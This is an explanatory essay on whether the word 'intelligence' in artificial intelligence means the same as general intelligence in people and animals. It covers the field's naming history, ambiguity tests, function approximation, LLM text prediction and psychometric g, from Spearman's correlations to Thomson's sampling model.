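# Whether "intelligence" in artificial intelligence means the same as general intelligence in people and animals

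## The question and the possible answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing in which researchers try to build machines that can do what people do by thinking. People called one another, and some animals, intelligent long before there were computers. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists still dispute whether the word means the same thing when applied to people, animals and machines, and whether a single property underlies all these uses.

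A chess program on a phone beats grandmasters and does nothing else. A crow bends a piece of wire into a hook and uses it to pull food out of a tube. A six-year-old picks up a new card game after watching two rounds. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that first learns to predict the next piece of text and then, in further training, to answer and act. An LLM of 2026 writes software and discusses most subjects. People call all four intelligent without confusing anyone.

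The chess program has only narrow competence, meaning that it does one kind of task well and none of its ability carries over to other kinds. The child has what many people call general intelligence, a disputed notion that can mean breadth of ability, a statistical factor in test scores, or the ability to learn new tasks. For now, the term means breadth of ability. If "intelligent" names a single property, the chess program has some of what the child has. If it doesn't, calling the program intelligent is no reason to expect it to resemble the child.

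### How the field got its name

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it. He argued that if the meaning of "think" depended on how people commonly use the word, a Gallup poll could settle the matter, which he found absurd. He proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

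Turing saw that a machine could lose the imitation game even if it did something that deserved to be called thinking, because what it did might be very different from what a man does. He granted that this objection was "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does manage to play well. A good performance therefore counts in a machine's favour much more than a bad one counts against it.

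The term "artificial intelligence" appeared five years later in a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). They asked for support for ten people to work for two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They started from the conjecture that someone could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They did not define intelligence, but they gave examples of what machines should learn to do: use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves.

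John McCarthy, a young mathematician, had picked the name "artificial intelligence", and his reasons had little to do with psychology. According to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, a history based largely on one participant's notes, he wanted a fairly neutral name. He thought "automata theory" was too narrow. He also thought "cybernetics", the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, was too focused on analogue devices, and using that name would have meant either accepting its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or arguing with him.

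The definition that people usually credit to the 1955 proposal comes from a later document. McCarthy (1956), in *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem*, a mailing list of participants, visitors and others, described the aim as getting machines to "behave in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The list names people who had taken part in the summer project, so he must have written it afterwards. (Solomonoff prints the sentence with the proposal, but notes that it is missing from her husband Ray's copy.)

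Under McCarthy's definition, a machine's behavior is intelligent if people would call a person intelligent for behaving the same way. This relies on the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" as applied to people, which McCarthy did not explain. His colleague Marvin Minsky proposed that machines should do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". This version at least concerns what a task requires rather than what people would say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* objects that both definitions "duck the question" of whether an act that shows intelligence in a person also shows it in a machine.

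Turing's example of a routine operation for a computer in 1950 was multiplying 3540675445 by 7076345687. Most people would call someone who did that instantly in their head intelligent, or at least remarkable. By McCarthy's definition, then, a pocket calculator behaves intelligently, but few people would accept that conclusion. They probably judge the person and the calculator differently because a person's feat is evidence of other abilities. Experience with people leads them to expect that someone who can calculate that fast, or win a chess championship, can also follow a conversation and find the way home. The same feat by a machine doesn't justify that expectation without a separate reason to think these abilities go together in machines too.

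The phrase "would be called" is also a problem because it makes the definition depend on popular opinion, which changes and which Turing had refused to settle the question by polling. In the late 1940s the computing enthusiast Edmund Berkeley counted any device that handled information flexibly as a thinking machine, including one with two light bulbs that readers could build at home. *Conjoined Twins*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, recounts that the pioneers of AI were stricter. Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell wrote an early program for proving theorems in logic, believed that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it processed a payroll. When chess programs later overtook grandmasters, people mostly concluded that chess does not need intelligence.

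Simon (1996) recalled in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that his and Newell's group preferred "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes" to "artificial intelligence". The first of these names contains no word for a human mental quality. But in that passage Simon objected to the word "artificial", because his dictionary listed "sham" and "spurious" among its synonyms. He found "simulate" no better. He accepted the name, judging that it might be "easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it".

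Simon also drew a distinction that helps clarify the word "intelligence". Glass coloured to look like sapphire is artificial sapphire, while a gem made in a laboratory and chemically indistinguishable from the natural stone is synthetic sapphire. Both are man-made and may fool a buyer, but only the synthetic gem is sapphire. The name "artificial intelligence" and McCarthy's definition both leave open whether machine intelligence is more like the glass or the synthetic gem.

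### One meaning or several

Medieval logicians called words with one meaning univocal, words with several related meanings analogical, and words with several unrelated meanings equivocal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Analogy* explains.

"Aunt" has one meaning, a parent's sister, which covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. "Bank" has two meanings, a financial institution and the edge of a river, which are unrelated in present-day English. "Healthy" lies in between because its meanings are distinct but related, a pattern linguists call polysemy. A healthy person is in good bodily condition, while a healthy diet keeps people in that condition. Aquinas used the same example in the thirteenth century in *On the Principles of Nature*, where the body is the subject of health, urine is its sign and food is its cause. The diet has none of the health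 that the person has, and is called healthy because of its effect on people.

Even if the child and the program are intelligent in very different ways, it doesn't follow that the word has two meanings. *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, a 1970s paper by the linguists Arnold Zwicky and Jerrold Sadock, concludes that a difference in how people understand a sentence is necessary for ambiguity but not sufficient. For example, "My sister is the Ruritanian Secretary of State" leaves open whether the sister is older or younger, left-handed or right-handed, but these differences don't give the sentence a second meaning.

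Linguists therefore use tests to tell whether a word has more than one meaning. The best known joins two uses of the word in one sentence, so that a single occurrence has to serve for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example "The colours and the feathers are light", which sounds like a bad pun because "light" means "not dark" for colours and "not heavy" for feathers. "Bank" fails in the same way in "The mortgage lender is a bank and so is the ground beside the river".

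Some people will think the sentence "The child and the program are both intelligent" is false, but it doesn't sound like a pun. That looks like evidence that "intelligent" has a single meaning here.

The evidence from the joining test is weak. "He is healthy and so is the food he prepares" also sounds fine, though "healthy" has two senses if any word does. The philosopher Emanuel Viebahn has argued, as Andrei Moldovan reports, that the test is unreliable for related senses. If "intelligence" has two senses here, they are related, since nobody thinks that human and machine intelligence share a name by accident.

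Liebesman and Magidor (2022) defend the test in *Ambiguity Tests, Polysemy, and Copredication*. They argue that an acceptable sentence counts against the test only if its two halves require different senses of a word, and that this is often doubtful. For example, "The book on the shelf is a bestseller" seems to require "book" to mean both a physical copy and a text. On their account, the text can be on the shelf through its copies, so one sense is enough.

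Even if they are right, the result for "intelligent" is modest. Liebesman and Magidor hold that when a joined sentence sounds fine, this shows at best that the word has one sense in that sentence, and that it may have others elsewhere. Someone who says that the child and the program are both intelligent may mean only something like "good at things that take people some thought", but may mean much more when describing the child alone.

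Another test weakly supports the opposite answer. A speaker can truly say "That bank isn't a bank", using the word in two senses, whereas "She is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" is a contradiction. "Artificial intelligence isn't intelligence" sounds like an opinion rather than a contradiction, and some people do hold it. But the adjective may explain this, since artificial flowers aren't flowers either, and nobody concludes that "flower" is ambiguous.

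A more basic reason sentence tests can't settle the question is that they test a word, and the question is also about a property. "Weed" has one clear meaning, a plant growing where a gardener does not want it, but weeds share no biological trait that sets them apart from other plants. "Intelligent" could likewise have one meaning even if the things it describes share no underlying property.

### Why the difference matters in arguments

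Equivocation is an error in which a word changes meaning between the steps of an argument, so that the conclusion does not follow. Here is a short example:

- Whatever is healthy is alive.
- Porridge is healthy.
- Therefore porridge is alive.

Each premise is true in the sense that first comes to mind. But "healthy" means "in good condition" when applied to organisms in the first premise, and "good for organisms" in the second. If it has the first meaning throughout, the argument is valid but the second premise is false, since porridge is not an organism in good condition. The reference site The Fallacy Files describes this as the typical pattern, in which the argument is invalid on one reading, has a false premise on the other, and proves nothing on either.

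An argument about AI can go wrong in the same way if "intelligent" has more than one sense, and the absurdity will be much harder to see than in the porridge example. The charge of equivocation is also easy to abuse. In *Ambiguity*, Bach (1998) warns that gratuitous claims of ambiguity make for overly simple solutions. Anyone who dislikes a conclusion about machines can claim that the word has changed meaning, so it is up to them to state both senses and show where the argument switches between them.

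### Five possible answers

How might the intelligence of the child, the crow, the chess program and the LLM be related? There are five main possibilities.

1. One property: all four have the same thing, in different amounts.
2. One property in different forms: all four have it, but it takes a different shape in each kind of creature or machine.
3. Related senses: the word has a primary sense, presumably the one for people, and other senses that depend on it, as with "healthy".
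4. A metaphor or mere label: applied to machines, the word is a figure of speech or a trade name, and it attributes no intelligence to them.
5. No such property even in people: human "intelligence" is a convenient word for a collection of separate abilities.

On the one-property view, machine intelligence is the same property as intelligence in people and animals, just as synthetic sapphire is real sapphire. It should then be possible, at least in principle, to rank people, animals and machines on one scale. If the ranking changes whenever someone picks a different set of tasks, that counts against the view.

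Turing's remark about machines that think very differently from a man suggests the second answer. Flight is similar in that birds flap their wings and airliners don't, but both fly in the same sense of the word. Anyone who gives this answer needs to explain what the different forms of intelligence have in common. This is easy for flight, where the common element is staying up and moving through the air, but hard for intelligence. If the common element is only doing well at something, a thermostat may count as intelligent.

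Related senses can look much like different forms, but a machine with a different form of intelligence is intelligent, while one called intelligent in a related sense may have no intelligence. An aeroplane does fly, though not as a bird does, whereas porridge is called healthy only because it is good for the people who eat it. If "intelligent" works like "healthy", a chess program might be called intelligent because its programmers used their intelligence to make it, or because its moves resemble those of an intelligent player, without being intelligent itself. Facts about intelligent people would then apply to such programs only where someone had shown a connection.

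The history of the field gives the label view some support. The Communications of the ACM column describes AI as having begun as "a brand", which researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win funding. It gives the example of A*, a route-finding method published in 1968 by a team working on a robot, whose three inventors became prominent figures in AI. Edsger Dijkstra had already devised a closely related method for the same job with no connection to AI, and intelligence was hardly what distinguished the two methods.

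But the origin of a name doesn't settle what it now applies to. A name chosen as a brand can turn out to be accurate, and a metaphor can become an ordinary sense of a word. This happened with computer "memory", which Communications of the ACM calls a borrowing from biology that was equally jarring at the time. People now mean it literally when they say a laptop has memory, though they don't expect it to remember things as a person does.

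The first four answers all assume that "intelligence" refers to something definite in people, which machines share, have in a different form, imitate or lack. The fifth rejects that assumption. If people have only separate abilities, machines can only be compared with them one ability at a time, and once those comparisons are complete, the question "Is it really intelligent?" has no further answer. Because the fifth answer is first a claim about people, it needs evidence from people.

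The answer can also differ from pair to pair. The crow and the child might have the same property in different forms, while the chess program is only called intelligent. Someone could accept both claims and remain undecided about the LLM.

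## Narrow competence as a function fitted to examples

In the 2010s, engineers built many narrowly competent programs by function approximation, which means adjusting a formula's many parameters until its outputs match given examples of inputs and outputs. A function is a rule that gives one output for each input. For a program that labels photographs, the input is a grid of pixels and the output is a word such as "banana" or "chihuahua". Nobody knows how to write that rule by hand, so engineers collect photographs that people have labelled and have a computer search for a formula that reproduces the labels.

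### How training works

A formula with one parameter is enough to show the procedure. Suppose a taxi ride of 1 km costs €3 and a ride of 2 km costs €6, and the formula is fare = w × distance. Training starts from an arbitrary value of w, say 1. The formula gives fares of €1 and €2, which are too low by €2 and €4. A common measure of error is the average of the squared differences, here (4 + 16)/2 = 10.

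The computer next works out which way to move w. At w = 1 the slope of the error is −10, so a slightly larger w gives a smaller error. The usual method, gradient descent, changes each parameter by a fraction of the slope, in the direction that reduces the error. With a fraction of 0.1, w goes from 1 to 2 and the error drops from 10 to 2.5. Further steps take w to 2.5, then 2.75, and on towards 3, where the error is zero, so the program approaches the fare of €3 per km without being given it. The same loop trains neural networks, the kind of formula behind most current AI, which have millions or billions of parameters.

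Engineers then test the formula on examples they held back, such as a ride of 1.5 km for €4.50. A good score shows that the program has done more than store the answers. But the held-back examples normally come from the same source as the rest. If all the rides were during the day and the night fare is double, the formula will pass its test and get every night ride wrong.

In *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera, 2025), Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas writes that the best a narrow image labeller of that decade could do was reproduce people's labels correctly, even for images it hadn't been trained on.

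### Inside and outside the range

The sine function is a wave that swings between −1 and 1 forever. Near zero, the cubic x − x³/6 closely approximates it.

| x | sin x | x − x³/6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.141 | −1.5 |
| 6 | −0.279 | −30 |

Someone who tested the cubic only between −1 and 1 would find only errors smaller than 0.01 and would have no warning of how it behaves at 6.

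(Strictly, this cubic comes from the behaviour of sine at zero and not from examples. But the cubic with the smallest squared error between −1 and 1 is almost the same, about 0.998x − 0.158x³, and it gives −28 at x = 6.)

A longer formula is accurate over a wider range but still fails beyond it. Adding the next term, x⁵/120, raises the value at x = 2 to 0.933, which is much closer to the true value, but the value at x = 6 becomes 34.8. Any polynomial that isn't constant eventually grows without limit in size, while sine stays between −1 and 1.

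### The universal approximation theorem

Neural networks are more flexible than cubics, and the universal approximation theorem describes how flexible they are. In the simplest kind of network, each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed curve, often S-shaped. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Subtracting a slightly shifted copy of an S-curve from the original makes a bump. *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates the theorem by building sin(x) from a row of such bumps.

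The theorem is that, for any continuous function (one without jumps) on a closed, bounded region and any margin of error, however small, some network with a single layer of such units stays within that margin of the function everywhere in the region. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that polynomials can do the same if their degree may grow without limit. A polynomial of high enough degree will therefore match sine to within the chosen margin from −6 to 6, but it will fail somewhere beyond 6.

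*Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't give the number of units needed for a given accuracy, or a way to find the right parameters. Even when good parameters exist, gradient descent may not reach them. The theorem also doesn't give the number of examples needed, and it doesn't constrain what the network does outside the chosen region.

People on both sides of the argument about AI cite the universal approximation theorem. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, write that a neural net can learn to approximate any function a computer can compute, given examples of its inputs and outputs. The theorem shows only that a net can represent such a function, not that it can learn it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, accepts that "representational capacity is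 not the bottleneck" but objects that the theorem covers only fixed functions on bounded regions, whereas people and animals are open systems that keep changing. The paper is right about the theorem, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that networks will fail, and only testing can show how far a particular network gets beyond its examples.

### Fitting functions and reasoning with models

The same cubic can also give the correct value of sine at x = 6. Sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.283, so its value at 6 is the same as at 6 − 6.283 = −0.283. The cubic gives −0.279 there, which is correct to three decimal places. The examples between −1 and 1 don't show that sine repeats, so someone has to know this and reason from it.

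In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017; final version 2018), the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche draws a similar distinction between model-based and function-based approaches to AI. To find dogs and hats in a photograph, a model-based program reasons with knowledge about dogs and hats, while a function-based program uses only a fitted function from pixels to labels. The 2018 version gives the example of a fire alarm. A function fitted to records of fires and alarms can predict that the alarm will sound when there is a fire. Someone who knows that smoke triggers the alarm can also work out that a guest with a cigarette might set it off, without ever having seen that happen.

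Darwiche thought that the success of neural networks had revealed more about the tasks than about the networks. Recognising objects turned out to need only a function simple enough to fit with the data and computers of the time. He also thought that users had lowered their standards, since a reader who knows no French is happy with any translation that conveys the gist. His remarks on what networks could not yet do are dated, because he wrote them before LLMs.

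The distinction is still useful, but it separates two ways of building a system and doesn't settle what a fitted function does. If tracking smoke lowers the error on enough examples, training may produce a network that tracks smoke. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig note that several networks stacked in the right way can perform the same calculations as any given program, which would include a model-based one. Darwiche himself remarked in a footnote that the nickname "curve-fitting" understates how richly structured these functions are.

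### High level, little breadth

Narrow competence doesn't always come from fitting a function to examples, and a system that reasons with a model can still be narrow. A pocket calculator is a standard example of narrow competence, but its designers build in the rules of arithmetic rather than fitting it to examples, so it can multiply numbers that no one has ever multiplied before. Another standard example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It applied the rules of the game to work out where millions of possible lines of play would lead. That is closer to reasoning with a model than to fitting a function, but the model covered only chess, so Deep Blue could do nothing else.

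The calculator and Deep Blue both have a high level but little breadth. Level is how well a system does its tasks, and breadth is how many kinds of task it can do. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, treats these as independent dimensions, citing calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were general but "barely articulate". However much Deep Blue improved at chess, it would have come no closer to general intelligence in the sense of breadth. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, holds that even an excellent IQ test score wouldn't justify assuming that a machine has general intelligence.

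### Whether "only a function" separates AI from minds

A person's behaviour can be described as a function, which weakens the objection, sometimes made by sceptics of AI, that a neural network only approximates one. Darwiche, who is no enthusiast for neural networks, grants that a function from inputs to outputs can capture every behaviour, "intelligent or not". For a brain, the inputs are signals from the senses and the outputs are mostly movements of muscles. What a person does also depends on what happened to them years ago, so the function would have to take a whole life history as its input and would be extremely large. Agüera y Arcas goes further and holds that a living organism is a composition of functions and therefore a function itself.

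Saying that a system "approximates a function" describes it at one level but doesn't by itself limit what it can do, just as calling a novel a string of letters doesn't limit how good it can be. The speed and inflexibility of fitted functions are also not unique to machines. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) compares systems that learn without a model to quick, intuitive human thought, and systems that solve problems with a model to slow, analytical thought. If that comparison holds, part of the human mind belongs in the same category as the image labeller.

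The objection does better when it becomes specific. "This network will fail on photographs taken at night" is a claim that someone can check. So is the claim that a system stops learning once it is in use. The text predictors that Agüera y Arcas's team made for phones kept their parameters fixed while people typed, whereas a brain goes on changing. These are real differences between particular machines and people, but the word "function" doesn't establish any of them. (Whether it matters how a system computes its function, for instance by looking up stored answers, is a separate question.)

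### Predicting text

An LLM is trained mostly on one task, predicting the next piece of text. Agüera y Arcas argues that doing this well requires many other abilities, so an LLM need not be as narrow as an image labeller, despite the reasoning so far. One of his test sentences is "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is _____". To finish it, a predictor needs to divide the height of the mountain (5,895 m) by the thickness of a US penny (1.52 mm), which gives about 3.9 million. To finish another, about what Jen's friends decided to do when she hadn't gone outside for days after her dog died, it has to work out what the friends thought Jen was feeling. Any test that people can put into words can take this form, so predicting text contains every task that someone can do at a keyboard. That includes most office work but excludes physical tasks such as walking a dog.

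Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, give a reason why training might produce this breadth. Learning that "morning" often follows "Good" requires little more than counting. But text covers everything from recipes to scientific findings, and its vocabulary includes abstractions, such as number words, that took many people a long time to devise. Lupyan and colleagues argue that if a powerful enough learner keeps reducing its error across all this text, it ends up with a model of the world as people see it.

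The argument from test sentences is strong for a perfect predictor but weaker for an actual one, which only has to be right often. Agüera y Arcas himself says that easy cases such as "Humpty _____" are more common than hard ones, so a small, mediocre model can be right often enough to speed up typing. He and most of his colleagues doubted that a better predictor would be enough to produce real AI, and he changed his mind only after long conversations in 2021 with LaMDA, a large Google model. Determining how broad today's models are requires measurement.

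A common reply is that language and reasoning are separable in people. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence that some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do mathematics and reason about causes. Other people speak almost normally despite an intellectual disability, so intact language doesn't guarantee the ability to think. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports on two patients who scored at or below chance on understanding sentences but could still work out the hidden rule that turned one list of numbers into another. In healthy adults, the brain's language areas showed little or no response to such puzzles.

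This evidence is good, but it bears on a different claim. These patients lost command of words and grammar, and predicting text takes more than that, because people also write down the results of their reasoning. Someone with perfect grammar who couldn't do arithmetic could not finish the sentence about Kilimanjaro. The human evidence does show that fluency is a poor sign of reasoning. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald et al., 2023) found the LLMs of the time surprisingly good at the rules of language and "spotty" at using it in the world.

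The evidence from adults also leaves open whether language helps people learn to reason, which is the closer parallel to training a model. Lupyan and colleagues point to deaf children without early access to a sign language, who struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding other minds. Fedorenko and colleagues answer that these children can still learn mathematics and build causal chains, though some kinds of reasoning develop late.

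Agüera y Arcas's answer, as Musser reports it, is that LLMs differ from people because they don't cleanly separate language from reasoning. That now looks wrong, or at least overstated. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six LLMs 46 tasks in language and in formal, social and physical reasoning. For each task, they disrupted the 0.1% of artificial neurons that contributed most to the answer and measured the effect on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain but only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Disrupting the neurons for a language task barely affected reasoning.

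He can give up that answer and keep the main claim, since a predictor could predict text well with separate machinery for each kind of problem. But Han and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a much smaller and older text predictor. It had a division between language and everything else but none between the kinds of reasoning, and it did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks.

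## General intelligence as measured in people and other animals

A tester measures how broad a system is by counting the kinds of task it can do. Psychologists have instead spent more than a century measuring whether people who do well on one mental test also do well on others. They do, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Researchers call this pattern the positive manifold and summarise it with a single statistical factor, g. "General intelligence" used to mean breadth of ability, but it now means this factor.

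The positive manifold is the best-known evidence against the idea that people have only a collection of separate abilities. Its strength as evidence depends on its cause, which psychologists still dispute.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, described experiments on 123 people, most of them schoolchildren. At a village school he measured how small a difference in pitch, brightness or weight each of 24 children could detect. He also obtained a ranking of the children by cleverness at school work. For common sense out of school, he asked the oldest child to rank her companions, and then asked the second oldest before the two could confer. That gave three senses and three rankings. All nine correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.38. (A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall in step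 and 0 when they are unrelated.)

At a preparatory school for boys bound for Harrow, Spearman compared school subjects with musical talent and a test of pitch.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
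| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

Every correlation is positive, and the numbers fall or stay level along each row, with one exception in the maths row. Spearman explained this by proposing that a boy's result in any subject depends on a factor common to all subjects and a factor specific to that one. A subject's correlation with the common factor is called its loading. If two subjects share only the common factor, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.63.

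Spearman's theory can be checked without knowing the loadings. The correlation of classics with maths times that of French with music is 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40. The correlation of classics with music times that of French with maths is 0.63 × 0.67 = 0.42. On this theory, both products contain the same four loadings, so they should be equal, and they nearly are. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and the possibility of a group turned out to matter.

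Spearman also worked out how to allow for poor measurement, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. His formula divides the observed correlation by √(a × b), where a and b are the correlations of each measure with a repeat of itself. He tested it with a man and a woman who each shot repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at 0.52, while his own series correlated with each other at 0.74 and hers at 0.36. The formula gives 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36), which is 1.00 to within rounding, as it should be because they had aimed at the same bands.

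The theory of one common factor failed in its original form. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains that larger and more varied sets of tests showed correlations that the common factor couldn't account for. Spearman had already found an example at the preparatory school, where two Latin papers shared something with each other that they didn't share with two French papers.

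### How researchers extract g

The usual method is to find the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person. Suppose there are k tests and every pair correlates at r. The researcher first rescales each test's scores to have a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so the total variance is k.

Since the tests are all alike in this example, they get equal weights, each 1/√k so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. The variance of the weighted sum is made up of k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) correlations of r, all divided by k. That comes to 1 + (k − 1)r, so the share of the total variance is

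(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. If every pair among ten tests correlated at 0.45, the first component would account for about 50% of the variance, since (1 + 9 × 0.45)/10 = 0.505, and each of the other nine would account for 5.5%. Ilić and Gignac report that in real data the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

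(Strictly, this is principal component analysis. Factor analysis in the narrow sense counts only the variance that tests share, and in this example it gives r itself, or 45%.)

The share of variance depends on both the number of tests and how strongly they correlate. At a correlation of 0.45, three tests give 63% and a hundred give 46%. Five tests that don't correlate at all still give 20%, because each accounts for a fifth of the total. A percentage of variance is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tests, which becomes important with animals.

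### Broad abilities below g

Modern models keep g but put other factors beneath it. According to *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), most researchers accepted g because of the psychologist John Carroll's 1993 reanalysis of more than 460 data sets on human abilities. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model combines his work with that of Raymond Cattell and John Horn. It has g at the top, about 16 broad abilities (including short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed) in the middle, and narrow abilities, such as arithmetic reasoning, at the bottom.

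Two of the broad abilities, fluid and crystallised, get most of the attention. People use fluid ability to solve unfamiliar problems where earlier knowledge helps little. In a common test of it, they see a grid of patterns with one missing and choose the pattern that completes it. Crystallised ability is the use of knowledge and skills already acquired, and vocabulary tests measure it. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, note that fluid ability declines with age while crystallised ability grows. A 70-year-old may therefore do better than a 25-year-old at crosswords but worse at pattern puzzles.

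In Cattell's investment theory, people use fluid ability to learn things, and what they learn becomes crystallised ability. Some researchers treat fluid ability and g as the same thing. Fluid ability is the part of the model closest to another sense of general intelligence, the ability to learn new tasks. But psychologists measure fluid ability by comparing people with one another.

### A town of identical people

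If ten thousand exact copies of one capable woman took ten mental tests, their scores would differ only by chance, and a chance error on one test would not predict the result on another. The correlations between tests would therefore be about zero and g would disappear, even though every copy could read, cook, argue, find her way home and learn a new card game as well as the original.

A strong general factor can also appear among things that have only a narrow ability. Suppose a factory makes pocket calculators with varying numbers of faulty keys. Those with fewer faulty keys score higher at addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so all the scores correlate positively and a strong general factor appears, even though the calculators can only do arithmetic.

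g describes how individuals differ, not how many kinds of thing any of them can do. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo et al., 2021) calls g "populational", meaning that it is a feature of the sample and not of one agent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that in psychology the term refers to correlations between abilities, not to their number.

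This also means that g is not a level that someone reaches. If everyone improved by the same amount on every test, the correlations would stay the same. Ilić and Gignac point out that researchers observe general intelligence in people at all levels of ability.

A person can still have a g score, which IQ tests estimate and which places that person relative to others who took the tests. Burkart and colleagues list school achievement, job performance and even survival among the things it helps predict, and it usually predicts them better than specific abilities do on their own. But it predicts how people will do compared with one another. We can't infer from an IQ of 100 that a person can hold a conversation, because people with much lower scores can do that too.

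### A cause or only a summary

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of g. Psychometric g is the statistical factor, and its existence is not in dispute. Psychological g would be something real in the mind or brain, such as mental energy or neural efficiency, that makes test scores correlate.

A factor can summarise many correlated measurements without corresponding to a single cause. Shalizi gives the example of a data set on car models, in which the leading factor correlated with price, engine size, length, weight and most other attributes. The factor amounted to the size of the car, which is a fair summary, but no single part of a car makes all those numbers rise together.

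A general factor also must appear whenever all the correlations between tests are positive. *Factor Models in Statistics*, from Shalizi's online notebooks, derives this from a theorem about matrices of positive numbers. To show how easily the factor can look impressive, Shalizi had a computer generate random positive correlations between five imaginary tests, with no underlying cause. In his first example, one factor described 56% of the variance. When he dropped the test that fitted worst, as a test designer might, the figure rose to 68%. Across a thousand repetitions, the average was 47%.

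The simulation shows that g need not be real just because it explains so much variance. It doesn't explain why real tests correlate positively, since Shalizi built the positive correlations into it. He accepts that almost any battery of mental tests produces such correlations, and there are at least four explanations for them.

The simplest explanation is that all the test scores share a single cause. For example, some people's brains might work faster or more efficiently, which would help on every test. If so, anything that changes this cause should shift all the scores together, and scores on the tests with the highest loadings on the general factor should shift most.

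Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1914 that independent causes could produce the same correlations as a general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 unrelated abilities, all equally important, and each test draws on 450 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 202 abilities, which is 45% of what each one uses, so they correlate at about 0.45. That matches the figure for people, even though the model has no general ability. In a battery of ten tests, fewer than one ability on average is used in all ten. If some tests use more abilities than others, their correlations are still products of loadings, as in Spearman's table. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, another of Shalizi's notes, confirms that Thomson's model and factor models produce the same patterns of correlation, so correlations alone can't decide between them. Other evidence might, because on Thomson's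 account an improvement in a few abilities should help only with the tests that use them.

In 2006 the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, a theory that also starts from separate processes but in which they improve one another as a child grows. A good memory makes it easier to learn words, and knowing more words makes it easier to reason about instructions and stories. If the theory is right, the correlations should be weak in small children and strengthen with age.

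Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Thomson's account. It adds that nearly every test draws on a few processes for controlling attention and holding information in mind, and that a weakness in these processes limits performance across the tests. Tests that demand the most attention and memory should therefore have the highest loadings on the general factor, and correlations between tests should be stronger among people with low scores.

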